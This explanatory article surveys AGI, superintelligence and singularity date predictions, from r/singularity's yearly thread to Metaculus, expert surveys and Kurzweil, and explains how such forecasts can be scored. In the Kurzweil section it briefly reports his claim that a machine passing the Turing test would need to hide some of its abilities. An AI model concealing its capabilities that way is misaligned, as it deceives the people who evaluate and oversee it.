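# The yearly "Singularity Predictions" thread on Reddit's r/singularity

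## The forum, the yearly thread and the three dates

r/singularity is a forum on Reddit, a website of discussion boards that its users run themselves. Its subject is the technological singularity, a supposed point after which AI-driven change becomes too fast or too deep for anyone to foresee. Once a year the forum has a "Singularity Predictions" thread, in which users post the years when they expect three events: artificial general intelligence (AGI), artificial superintelligence (ASI) and the singularity itself. Roughly, AGI is an AI that matches people across nearly all mental tasks, and ASI is one far better than the best people at nearly all of them.

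The forum describes itself as "everything pertaining to the technological singularity and related topics", according to The Hive Index's *About r/singularity*, an entry in a directory of online communities. Daily discussion ranges widely. The Lurk Report's *The Singularity Is Becoming a Deployment Problem*, a newsletter's account of one month on the forum in 2026, covers a robot that beat a human half-marathon time, AI video clips that led people to say Hollywood was finished, and a thread about universal basic income that became an argument over ownership. Most of that concerns what capable AI does to society once it exists, while the yearly thread is about when it will arrive.

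The forum had roughly 4.0 million members as of November 2026, according to The Hive Index. About 85% of them joined in the two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, roughly 1.6 million in 2023 and 1.8 million in 2024. The directory lists only about 129,000 new members for the nine years from 2013 to 2021, and has no figure for 2022. Growth slowed after 2024, to 342,000 new members in 2025 and 223,000 in 2026 up to November. The 2021 and 2024 threads therefore drew on very different memberships, so if the typical date moved between them, the newcomers could be the reason even if no individual changed their mind. Membership is also a poor guide to how many people answer the thread, since people can join without posting.

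### The thread and its missing history

Participants write a year beside each event, as in this invented example: "AGI 2027, ASI 2029, singularity 2035". Each is a point prediction, a single year with no probability attached, so someone who thinks AGI in 2027 is slightly more likely than not would write the same thing as someone who is nearly certain of it. It's also unclear what the year means. It could be the most likely year, the year by which the chance passes one half, or just the year that feels right.

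Similar exercises elsewhere have had the same problem. *Quick Polls on AI Timelines*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked for the year of AGI, the year of the singularity and the year things go "crazy", with high unemployment or widespread political unrest among the possible signs. One reader suggested that respondents start their comments with a line such as "50% chance" by a given year, so that others could tell what they were predicting. The organiser adopted the suggestion.

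It is unconfirmed who started the r/singularity thread, or in what year. Searches of the web, the news and research papers found no independent account of its origin or of how its wording changed. The threads themselves would presumably settle much of this, but the research tool used here blocked access to the 2024 thread, and the threads from other years were not read either. Press profiles of the forum, which the search did not reach, may have the answer. It is also unknown whether the yearly post defines the three terms, and whether it included all three from the start. The definitions matter because the dates depend heavily on them.

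### Why three dates and not one

People disagree about which tasks count towards AGI and how well a machine has to do them, even though AGI looks like the easiest of the three to define. Two users can agree on every fact about a system that outperforms professional mathematicians but can't run a small office unsupervised, and still disagree about whether it is AGI. *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly review of other people's AI forecasts, says that "AGI" is becoming a less useful term and that forecasters should therefore specify what observation would count.

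The standard definition of ASI comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a 2016 survey of experts by Müller and Bostrom, repeats it, describing an intellect that thinks far better than humans in "virtually all domains of interest". *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) uses a stricter version, in which an ASI must far surpass even the smartest human in every domain. Under the stricter version, a single field where AI fell short would delay the date, possibly by years.

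In the usual account, AGI leads to ASI by doing research. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* argues that once an AGI can do science as well as any human, its developers can make many copies and divide among them the work of designing a more powerful successor. That is a reason to expect ASI after AGI, but it doesn't determine how long the delay will be. The copies need computers to run on, and they have to run experiments, some of which can't be sped up. A person can therefore consistently believe that AGI is close and ASI is far off.

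The singularity is the hardest to define. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as the last step of a sequence in which AI reaches the human level and builds systems that surpass it, and those systems then improve themselves so quickly that humans lose control of development and it becomes hard to predict. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers notes that people now often use the word for the self-improvement itself. *Quick Polls on AI Timelines* offered respondents several definitions, including a point beyond which nobody can predict and explosive economic growth.

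Unpredictability is an especially awkward test. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) quotes a comment by Bostrom, who doubts that everything beyond the singularity would be unpredictable. He thinks some things can be predicted with reasonable confidence, for example that a superintelligence would start colonising space in an expanding sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If he's right, ASI could arrive and do enormous things without a singularity, defined this way, ever happening.

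### Reading one entry

In the invented entry from earlier (AGI 2027, ASI 2029, singularity 2035), the first date shows how close the poster thinks we are to AGI. The gaps between the dates, which are arguably more interesting, show how fast the poster expects things to move afterwards.

The two-year gap between AGI and ASI implies that machines doing AI research make progress quickly, though not overnight. Because the entry gives only calendar years, the gap could be anywhere from thirteen months (December 2027 to January 2029) to almost three years (January 2027 to December 2029).

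The superintelligence then exists for six years before the singularity happens. The most natural explanation is that factories, power stations and robots take time to build, even if the designs are excellent. One participant in the *Quick Polls*, reasoning similarly, allowed that explosive economic growth might come with AGI or even before it, but reserved the word "singularity" for explosive physical growth, with physical resources doubling every year or faster, and predicted it for 2040. Alternatively, our imaginary user may mean something by "singularity" that depends on people changing as well as machines.

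Adding ten years to every date in the entry would leave the gaps between them unchanged. The user would expect AGI later but would still expect the singularity eight years after it. A user who put all three events in 2040 would be predicting a later but far more sudden change. Anyone who collects only the AGI dates from such a thread will miss this disagreement about how quickly the singularity will follow AGI.

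### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

People were putting dates on this long before Reddit existed. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) set out the argument that most later versions build on. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. That prediction is vague, but it includes a deadline and a probability (above one half), which is more information than a year alone. Five years later, in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) still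 expected the machine within a few decades and suggested founding an association to deal with the dangers.

Predicting separate dates for separate milestones also has a precedent. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, estimated dates for six milestones, from a very general theory of problem solving to machines with capacities well beyond a single human's. The cost estimates assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every four years, so a machine equivalent to one human brain that cost $10 million in 1985 would cost about $10,000 by 2025, and $100 million would then buy 10,000 of them.

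Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, firmly attached the word "singularity" to superhuman intelligence. Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, predicted the creation of greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, largely by extending the trend in computer hardware. Another writer, Charles Platt, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for the previous thirty years, and the date in a forecast of "thirty years from now" can keep moving later. So Vinge gave calendar years, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The yearly thread also asks for calendar years, which fixes the date within a single entry, though users can post a later year next time.

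Vinge's definition doesn't fit the thread's three-part format well. He treats superhumanity as the essence of the singularity and expects the runaway to follow soon after, wondering what the world will look like a month or two after it starts, "or a day or two". On that view ASI and the singularity are practically the same event, and the six-year gap in the invented entry makes no sense. AGI might not even come first, because building an intelligent computer is only one of the four routes to superhuman intelligence that Vinge lists. The others are large networks that "wake up", interfaces that join people closely to computers, and biological improvement of the human brain.

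Vinge also wrote that we might never see a singularity if single neurons do far more computing than people generally believe. Most participants at a 1992 workshop he describes thought hardware as powerful as a brain was ten to forty years off, but a minority suspected that neurons were that powerful, in which case the machines of the day might fall short by as much as ten orders of magnitude. The thread's three-date format has no obvious place for the answer "never."

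The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil gave the dates that best fit the thread's format, and enthusiasts can compare their own predictions with his. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he recounts predicting in 1999 that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that it could converse by text indistinguishably from a human. He repeated this prediction in 2005, along with a date of around 2045 for the singularity. By "singularity" he means people merging with AI, by connecting their brains to computers in the cloud and expanding their intelligence millions of times over. This differs from both the arrival of superhuman AI and the explosion that Good described.

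The 2029 date is strictly for passing a conversation test, but readers have long treated it as a date for AGI, as *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) does. Kurzweil encourages this reading. *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045* (Galeon and Reedy, 2017) quotes him equating a pass with "human levels of intelligence". In the 2024 book he goes further and argues that a machine able to pass would be far beyond the best humans in most fields, and would have to hide some of its abilities, since solving any mathematics problem instantly would give it away. By the thread's definitions that is getting close to ASI, but his publisher's cover text puts superintelligence in the 2030s. Written as a forum entry, Kurzweil's view is something like AGI 2029, ASI in the 2030s, singularity 2045. That leaves sixteen years between AGI and the singularity, twice as long as in the invented entry.

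Where does 2045 come from? AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the calculation from the 2005 book, and it is mostly arithmetic about hardware:

- In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys about 10¹⁷ computations per second. The world spends about $10¹² a year on computing, which is a billion purchases of that size, so each year's new machines add at least 10²⁶ computations per second.
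- Kurzweil puts all living human brains together at about 10²⁶ computations per second. One year's production of hardware therefore matches the whole of humanity by the early 2030s.
- By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone buys 10²⁶. A year's production is then a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

Kurzweil places the singularity at the last of these points because he thinks the early 2030s do not yet bring a profound enough expansion of intelligence. AI Impacts finds it puzzling, and I think any reader would, that matching all of humanity every year would not transform the world but a billion times as much would. A billion might serve as an upper limit, by which something disruptive must surely have happened, but that is different from predicting a date. The calculation also covers only hardware. Kurzweil agrees that software matters and expects it to come from a fast-growing understanding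 of the brain, but AI Impacts points out that he never measures that growth in years or compares it with the growth in hardware.

The 2045 date depends on Kurzweil's choice of threshold as much as on the trend. Someone who accepted all his hardware figures but set the threshold at matching humanity could post a singularity date in the early 2030s.

Kurzweil himself has hardly changed his dates. When Ira Flatow of Science Friday interviewed him about the 2024 book, he said a machine would probably pass the Turing test before 2029, but he saw no reason to change that prediction. He also kept 2045 for the singularity. Taken at face value, his answer lengthens the gap between human-level AI and the singularity.

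## How predicted dates have moved

Kurzweil kept his dates for about two decades, but it is unknown whether users of r/singularity have kept theirs, because searches found no independent count of the dates in the yearly thread for any year. Better records exist for the forecasting site Metaculus, for academic AI researchers, and for users of two discussion sites, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum. These are different people answering different questions, so their figures are not estimates for r/singularity, but they give a sense of how far such dates can move and why.

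### Measuring a shift

In an invented example, a group's median date for AGI (the middle answer when sorted by date) is 2045 in 2018 and 2030 in 2024. The date has moved 15 years earlier in six years, or 2.5 years per year. The horizon, the number of years from the prediction to the predicted date, has shrunk by 21 years, from 27 to 6. Six of those years are due to the passage of time, and the other 15 are due to a change in the answers.

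A second invented group has a median prediction of 2028 in 2018 and 2034 in 2024. Its horizon is ten years both times, because the predicted date moved six years later over six years. Vinge gave calendar years to try to avoid this problem. Someone who keeps the same date, as Kurzweil does, shows no movement on the first measure, but their horizon shrinks by a year every year.

### Metaculus

Anyone can submit a forecast on Metaculus, which combines the forecasts into a community estimate. Its two main AGI questions both date from 2020. In *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, Anthony (2020) asked when such a system would be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". According to the AI news site The Decoder, the system must handle tasks that a typical college graduate finds easy, such as solving the mathematics section of the SAT from a picture, and must explore all 24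 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A single system must do all of this and be able to explain how it works.

The second question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, omits the word "weakly" and has stricter criteria. One is that the system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try hard to identify the machine and can send it images and audio.

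The table gives the median for each question over time. One figure comes from Longterm Wiki, which keeps copies of Metaculus pages. Several others also come from saved copies. For those, the first column gives the date of the copy, so the estimate may be a little older.

| Estimate from | Weakly general AI | General AI | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – | The Decoder |
| 2022 | October 2042 | – | The Decoder |
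| 2023 | January 2026 | – | The Decoder |
| December 2024 | December 2026 | – | Metaculus |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 | Metaculus |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | Anthony |
| February 2026 | – | April 2033 | Longterm Wiki |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | – | Metaculus |
| Mid to late 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | Metaculus |
| Late 2026 | – | April 2030 | Metaculus |

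The predicted date for weakly general AI moved about 24 years earlier between 2020 and 2023, or roughly eight years per calendar year, then began moving later. From December 2024 to June 2026, four estimates in a row put the event about two years away, as in the second invented group. Only the latest estimate differs, putting it about one year away.

The criteria are a likelier reason for the later date than a halt in AI progress during those eighteen months. Somebody has to test one system on the whole list, including an old video game. There is little commercial reason to do that, and the date can move later just because nobody has run the test.

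The median date for general AI was April 2030 in February 2025, moved to June 2033, and was back at April 2030 by late 2026. Over that period, the time left until the median date fell from about five years to about three and a half. The middle half of the Metaculus distribution also narrowed, from between October 2026 and April 2038 in the February 2025 estimate to between March 2028 and October 2036 in the estimate from mid to late 2026. Part of that narrowing occurred because the earliest dates drop out when they pass without AGI.

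Metaculus also asks how long after weakly general AI the first superintelligent AI will arrive, which is the closest match to the gap between the AGI and ASI dates in a forum entry. The median answer fell from 32.8 months in October 2025 to 28.1 months in 2026. The middle half of the 2026 answers ranged from about eight months to almost ten years.

### Surveys of AI researchers

In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom asked respondents for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), assuming that science continued without major disruption. The median year for 50% was 2040. The mean was 2081, because respondents could pick any year up to 5000, and a few very late answers raise the mean with no equally early answers to offset them. Medians are therefore the better guide in all of these polls.

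AI Impacts, a research group, has run the longest series of surveys with consistent wording. In its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, machine learning researchers estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a much higher bar than Müller and Bostrom's, which required machines to do most human professions as well as a typical person. The respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would reach the higher bar by about 2061, which AI Impacts noted was later than in comparable earlier surveys.

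*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review, gives the next two medians as 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. The researchers' date barely moved for six years, then came 13 years closer in the fourteen months between the last two surveys, a period that included ChatGPT's release. Measured from the year of each survey, the date went from 45 years away to 38, and then to 24.

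AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* had 2,778 respondents and kept almost all of the earlier questions. It also included a similar question about the full automation of labour, which concerns whole occupations, whereas HLMI concerns tasks. The median answer was 2116, 69 years later than the median for HLMI. A machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people ought to be able to do every job, so this gap is hard to defend as a considered view. AI Impacts reports that the two questions have always produced very different answers. Both dates moved earlier after 2022, by between one and five decades.

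Searches found no later median in this series. The nearest recent figure is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which draws on a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and skilled forecasters. In April and May 2026, the panellists estimated when most of them would agree that AGI exists. The median was 2050, about twenty years later than the Metaculus date. The wording of the question probably explains part of the gap, since the panellists' agreement could come well after AGI does.

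### LessWrong and the EA Forum

Users of LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, have run an irregular census since 2009. One question, almost unchanged since then, is "By what year do you think the Singularity will occur?" The median answer was 2067 in 2009, 2080 in 2011, and 2040 in both 2023 and 2024. The organiser invited users to another round in *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey*, but searches found no published results from it.

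Between 2011 and 2023, the predicted date moved 40 years earlier, or a little over three years per calendar year. Much of this shift happened during a gap in the record. The 2022 median was earlier than the dates three quarters of respondents gave in 2016. But 3,083 people answered in 2016 and only 186 in 2022, so most of the 2016 respondents did not answer in 2022.

The 2023 LessWrong survey also asked by what year AI would be able to do "intellectual tasks that expert humans currently do". The median answer was 2030, ten years before the median for the singularity. *Quick Polls on AI Timelines* put the same two questions to EA Forum users in late 2025, asking for the year that each event was equally likely to come before or after. The medians were 2035 for AGI and 2038.5 for the singularity, so EA Forum users expected AGI later and the singularity sooner than LessWrong users had in 2023.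 This was a single poll, so it doesn't show whether EA Forum users' predictions have moved.

Voters' median date for the world getting "crazy" was about one year after their median date for AGI. But when the organiser matched each person's two answers, the typical gap was about three years. Subtracting one median from another therefore doesn't give the gap that a typical person expects.

### Definitions, newcomers and evidence

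If people start using "AGI" for less capable systems, their predicted dates get earlier even if they have learned nothing new. One sign of this is a comment on the *Quick Polls* that some people already call o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, AGI. In the 2023 LessWrong census, 31 of 425 respondents also gave 2023 or an earlier year for expert-level intellectual work, and the organiser conceded that those who thought GPT models already did such work had a point about the wording. Excluding these respondents still left the median at 2030, so the effect was small at that stage.

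Looser definitions also can't explain much of the movement in the AI Impacts series, where the date came 13 years closer though the wording hardly changed. They are an even worse explanation for Metaculus in 2025, when the date for general AI moved three years later. But these questions have written definitions. The difference between 2047 and 2116 shows how much wording can affect the date. If a forum's users slowly changed what they meant by AGI, their dates could shift by decades with no change in what they expected to happen.

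New members are harder to rule out as an explanation. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median date was 2040 among people at a conference on AGI and 2050 among members of the Greek AI association. Groups differ far more on some newer questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of staff at the AI company Anthropic expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults.

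The mix of respondents changed in most of these series. AI Impacts drew its 2022 respondents from two conferences and its 2023 respondents from six publication venues. About 55% of those who told the 2023 LessWrong census how long they had been in the community said five years or less, so they joined after the 2016 census. The organiser of the EA Forum poll suspected that people working on AI were more likely to vote and expected earlier dates.

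People who think the question has no good answer also tend to drop out. One EA Forum user, commenting on the poll, doubted that anyone could pick a median year for AGI better than a random number generator could. The user tried one and got 2158, then 2083. The same user put the chance of AGI by the end of 2035 at well under 1 in 10,000. Someone with that view has a reason not to post a date, and the median then comes only from people who are comfortable giving one.

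Questioning the same people repeatedly avoids this problem. The Forecasting Research Institute does this with its panel. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, it found that both experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) came to expect AI to have a greater impact by 2040. Newcomers are unlikely to explain this change. Someone could do a similar analysis of r/singularity by following only the users who post in several years.

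The main reasons to think new evidence moved the dates are the timing of the changes and how much recent results surprised experts. The researchers' date barely changed until 2022, then jumped during a year of rapid, very public progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from one calendar quarter. Scores on other sets may differ, but anyone who had expected that result in 2030 had good reason to make their other predictions earlier.

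Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of progress and found that most people had underestimated it. Superforecasters underestimated it the most, while AI company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, though only slightly. Yet *2025 in AI predictions* found that predictions about 2025 had mostly overestimated AI. It attributes this to a selection effect in which people who make notable predictions about the near future tend to be those who expect a lot to happen soon. Both findings can be true because Todd assessed broad groups as well as prominent individuals.

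All three explanations probably contribute, in proportions that vary by group. New evidence seems to be the largest factor for the researchers. For LessWrong, the largest factor is hard to identify because the biggest change in predicted dates coincides with the biggest turnover of respondents.

### The dates in late 2026

Several people publicly changed their predictions in November 2026, a shift that newcomers and differing definitions can't explain. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had been tracking when its members expected a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected it soonest, gave it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. By 10 November, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters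 thought it would probably happen in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

Their reason was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR judged that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. It guessed that AI itself was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. Nine days later, Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* that some experts thought superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027.

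The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also roughly halved his estimate of the time left until superintelligence during 2026. Earlier in the year, he would have put it at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics.

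The researcher Ege Erdil still expected a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published on 27 November 2026, Erdil gave 2040 as the median date for full automation, but also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. An entry in the yearly thread has room only for the 2040 date, so readers would assume Erdil had ruled out the 2020s.

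## How to tell whether a predicted date was any good

If 2027 ends without AGI, the user who posted "AGI 2027, ASI 2029, singularity 2035" will look wrong. But the entry gives no probability, so nobody can tell whether this was an unremarkable miss or a serious mistake. A few years later, even the user may not remember how sure they were.

People may disagree about whether AGI has arrived. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". Neither named a definition or a test, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Other specialists disagreed with OpenAI, as Information Age reported in *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Someone who had posted "AGI 2026" could therefore cite Huang to claim the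 prediction was correct, and a critic could cite the specialists to dispute it.

The usual remedy is a resolution criterion, a rule fixed in advance for deciding whether a prediction came true. Most definitions of AGI are too loose to serve as one. OpenAI's charter, which Hanna and Bender (2025) quote in *The Myth of AGI*, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This doesn't specify whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages, or who does the comparing. Even a numerical criterion needs to specify how the test is run. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an AI has to work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. Whether it met a criterion of "90% on ARC-AGI-3" would therefore depend on the software,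 which hardly anyone would think to specify.

### From a year to a score

The user could make the invented entry scorable by writing, "There is a 70% chance that, by 31 December 2027, some AI system will have met the criteria of the stricter Metaculus question on general AI." The criteria may not capture what the user means by AGI, but someone else can check whether they have been met. A second user might give the same event a 20% chance.

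The standard way to score probability forecasts comes from meteorology. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) proposed squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If AGI hasn't arrived by the deadline, a user who gave it a 70% chance scores 0.7² = 0.49, and one who gave it a 20% chance scores 0.2² = 0.04.

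| Stated chance of AGI by the end of 2027 | Score if it arrives | Score if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 |

A bare "AGI 2027" could belong in any of the last three rows. If AGI doesn't arrive, the same entry scores 0.25 when read as an even chance and 1.00 when read as a certainty. (Brier's original formula also adds the squared error for the opposite outcome, "no AGI", which doubles every number in the table. On that scale the 70% forecast scores 0.98.)

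Brier wanted a score that forecasters couldn't improve by misstating their beliefs. Someone who believes the chance is *p* but states *q* can expect a score of *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The second term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so forecasters get the lowest, and therefore best, expected score by stating what they believe. A user who thinks the chance is 70% expects to score 0.21 by saying so, 0.25 by saying 50%, and 0.30 by saying 100%.

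This works well for rain because there are many days to score. In Brier's example, a forecaster made ten forecasts, it rained three times, and the score was 0.19 on the original scale. Saying "30%" every time would have scored 0.42, so the forecaster was distinguishing wet days from dry ones. AGI forecasts can't be compared this way because AGI arrives at most once and nobody knows its base rate, so the user who said 20% may just have been lucky.

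Scores on AGI itself also fail to penalise excessive scepticism until AGI arrives. Each year before then, whoever gave the lowest probability gets the best score. Someone who says 0% every year will have a perfect record until the year AGI comes, when they will get the worst possible score.

Questions about smaller, nearer events partly avoid the long wait to check a predicted date. In December 2024, a writer for the blog Planned Obsolescence registered forecasts for the end of 2025 in a survey with set questions about benchmark scores, risk categories, AI companies' revenue and public interest in AI. The writer was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. Finding those errors within about a year is much more useful to a forecaster than learning in 2035 that a date was wrong.

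### Ninety-five old predictions

Most people who have predicted human-level AI gave neither a probability nor a criterion, so researchers have looked for patterns in the dates instead. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for an AI with roughly human abilities.

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, or the year to which the predictor gave a 50% chance. If someone had dated only superintelligence, or only some partial form of AI, he used that date without correcting it. As AI Impacts points out in *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, his method could put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, though the two speakers probably mean much the same thing. Anyone compiling dates from r/singularity would have to make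 similar choices.

Armstrong and Sotala expected the predictions to be poor. Experts tend to do well when they repeat a task and quickly find out whether they were right, and nobody predicting human-level AI had received that feedback. Many predictors also argued that AI would arrive once computers reached some level of power, as Kurzweil did to get the date 2045. Armstrong and Sotala accept this argument only if the predictor can show that AI needs no new ideas, because people are fairly good at estimating how long hard work will take and bad at estimating when someone will have an insight.

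They then tested two popular theories about how people pick their dates. The first, the Maes-Garreau law, is that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from dying. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 (22%) of those fell within five years of the expected death. AI Impacts later found almost no correlation between age and the predicted wait (−0.017), whereas the theory implies that older people should expect AI sooner.

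The second theory, that people always predict AI will arrive in 15 to 25 years, did better. Such a date is soon enough to make a researcher's work seem important, but the researcher will probably have retired before anyone can call it wrong. Armstrong and Sotala found that 21 of 62 predictions they classed as expert (34%) and 13 of 33 they classed as non-expert (39%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead. They considered this weak evidence for the theory.

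They also found that 15 predictions whose dates had already passed had a similar spread of horizons, and took this as a sign that newer predictions might suffer from the same errors. That comparison is awkward because the failed group can't include long-range predictions whose dates haven't arrived, such as one made in 1970 for 2050.

Their most striking conclusion was that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. It was based on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for whether someone was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column about how each person arrived at their prediction, in which "expert authority" seems to have covered both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. I. J. Good and Hans Moravec, among others, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and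 Sotala agreed that this was an error, and Armstrong supplied new figures:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in over 75 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

People working specifically on AGI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did, though the samples are small. They may have known more, or they may have chosen the field because they already thought AGI was close. We can't tell which from the dates alone.

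AI Impacts regrouped the database and also removed duplicates, survey averages, repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, and some entries that weren't about general AI. It added a few missing predictions, which brought the total to 65. The median date stayed at 2030, and the mean moved only from 2040 to 2046. Predictions from before and after 2000 put AI a similar number of years away, which fits the idea that AI stays the same distance away, but most of them were made within twenty years of one another.

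AI Impacts compared public predictions with surveys of similar people and found that about half of the surveys gave dates roughly a decade later, while the rest gave about the same dates. People who volunteer a prediction are more likely to have something exciting to say. Everyone in the r/singularity thread volunteered, so its dates are probably earlier than those from a survey of all the subreddit's members would be.

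This selection effect may explain some of the early field's reputation for optimism. All six predictions from before 1980 had horizons shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. But the 63 researchers in an early survey by Michie were not much more optimistic than those in modern surveys, according to AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*.

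### Who does the marking

Kurzweil's predictions have been graded more often than most people's, and the grades differ widely. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described the world of 2009. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he counted 147 predictions for that year and marked 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two categories together give the 86% success rate he claims.

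In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) split Kurzweil's predictions into 172 statements and had nine volunteers, recruited on LessWrong and r/Futurology, judge them. They rated 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. For a second group of volunteers, the figures were 30% and 57%. Armstrong still thought Kurzweil had done much better than chance, but considered him a very poor judge of his own record.

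Much of the gap comes from wording. Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marked this correct because people carried phones in their shirt pockets and wore iPods as pins. He also counted cameras and music players as portable computers, so by his count most portable computers had no keyboard. *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, in IEEE Spectrum, mocks a similar defence of his claim that computers would "disappear" by 2010.

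How one counts predictions also affects the percentage correct. One volunteer marked a prediction about intelligent roads for long-distance travel as false, and the next sentence, that local roads would still be mostly conventional, as true. That counted as one miss and one hit, though the second prediction was much easier. Under this kind of scoring, anyone can raise their success rate by adding obvious predictions.

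### Three yearly reviews

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has made his predictions unusually easy to check. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He predicted that each event would happen "by" a year, "no earlier than" a year, or "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) reports that he has never changed the original wording, and judges that the predictions have held up pretty well, though he was "a little too optimistic" overall.

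In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a mid-2026 update, Brooks judged seven more of his predictions before their dates had passed, leaving 19 open. One was that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so Brooks thought 50 by the end of 2027 was impossible. He had also predicted more than one suborbital tourist flight a week by 2026, and he marked that wrong.

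A prediction of "no earlier than 2028" is correct if the event happens in 2028, in 2128 or never. It is wrong only if the event happens sooner, which would mean the prediction was too pessimistic. Brooks now calls his predictions about people on Mars "wildly optimistic", yet he expects to be able to mark them as not wrong in 2032 and 2036. His predictions can be marked wrong for being too optimistic only when he adds a "by" date, as he did for dexterous robot hands, which he predicted no earlier than 2030 and by 2040.

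He has also added a category called "hemming and hawing" for cases where something seems to have happened but isn't what people were promised. His example is Waymo's taxis, which call on remote human helpers when they get stuck. A judge of AGI predictions would probably need this category often.

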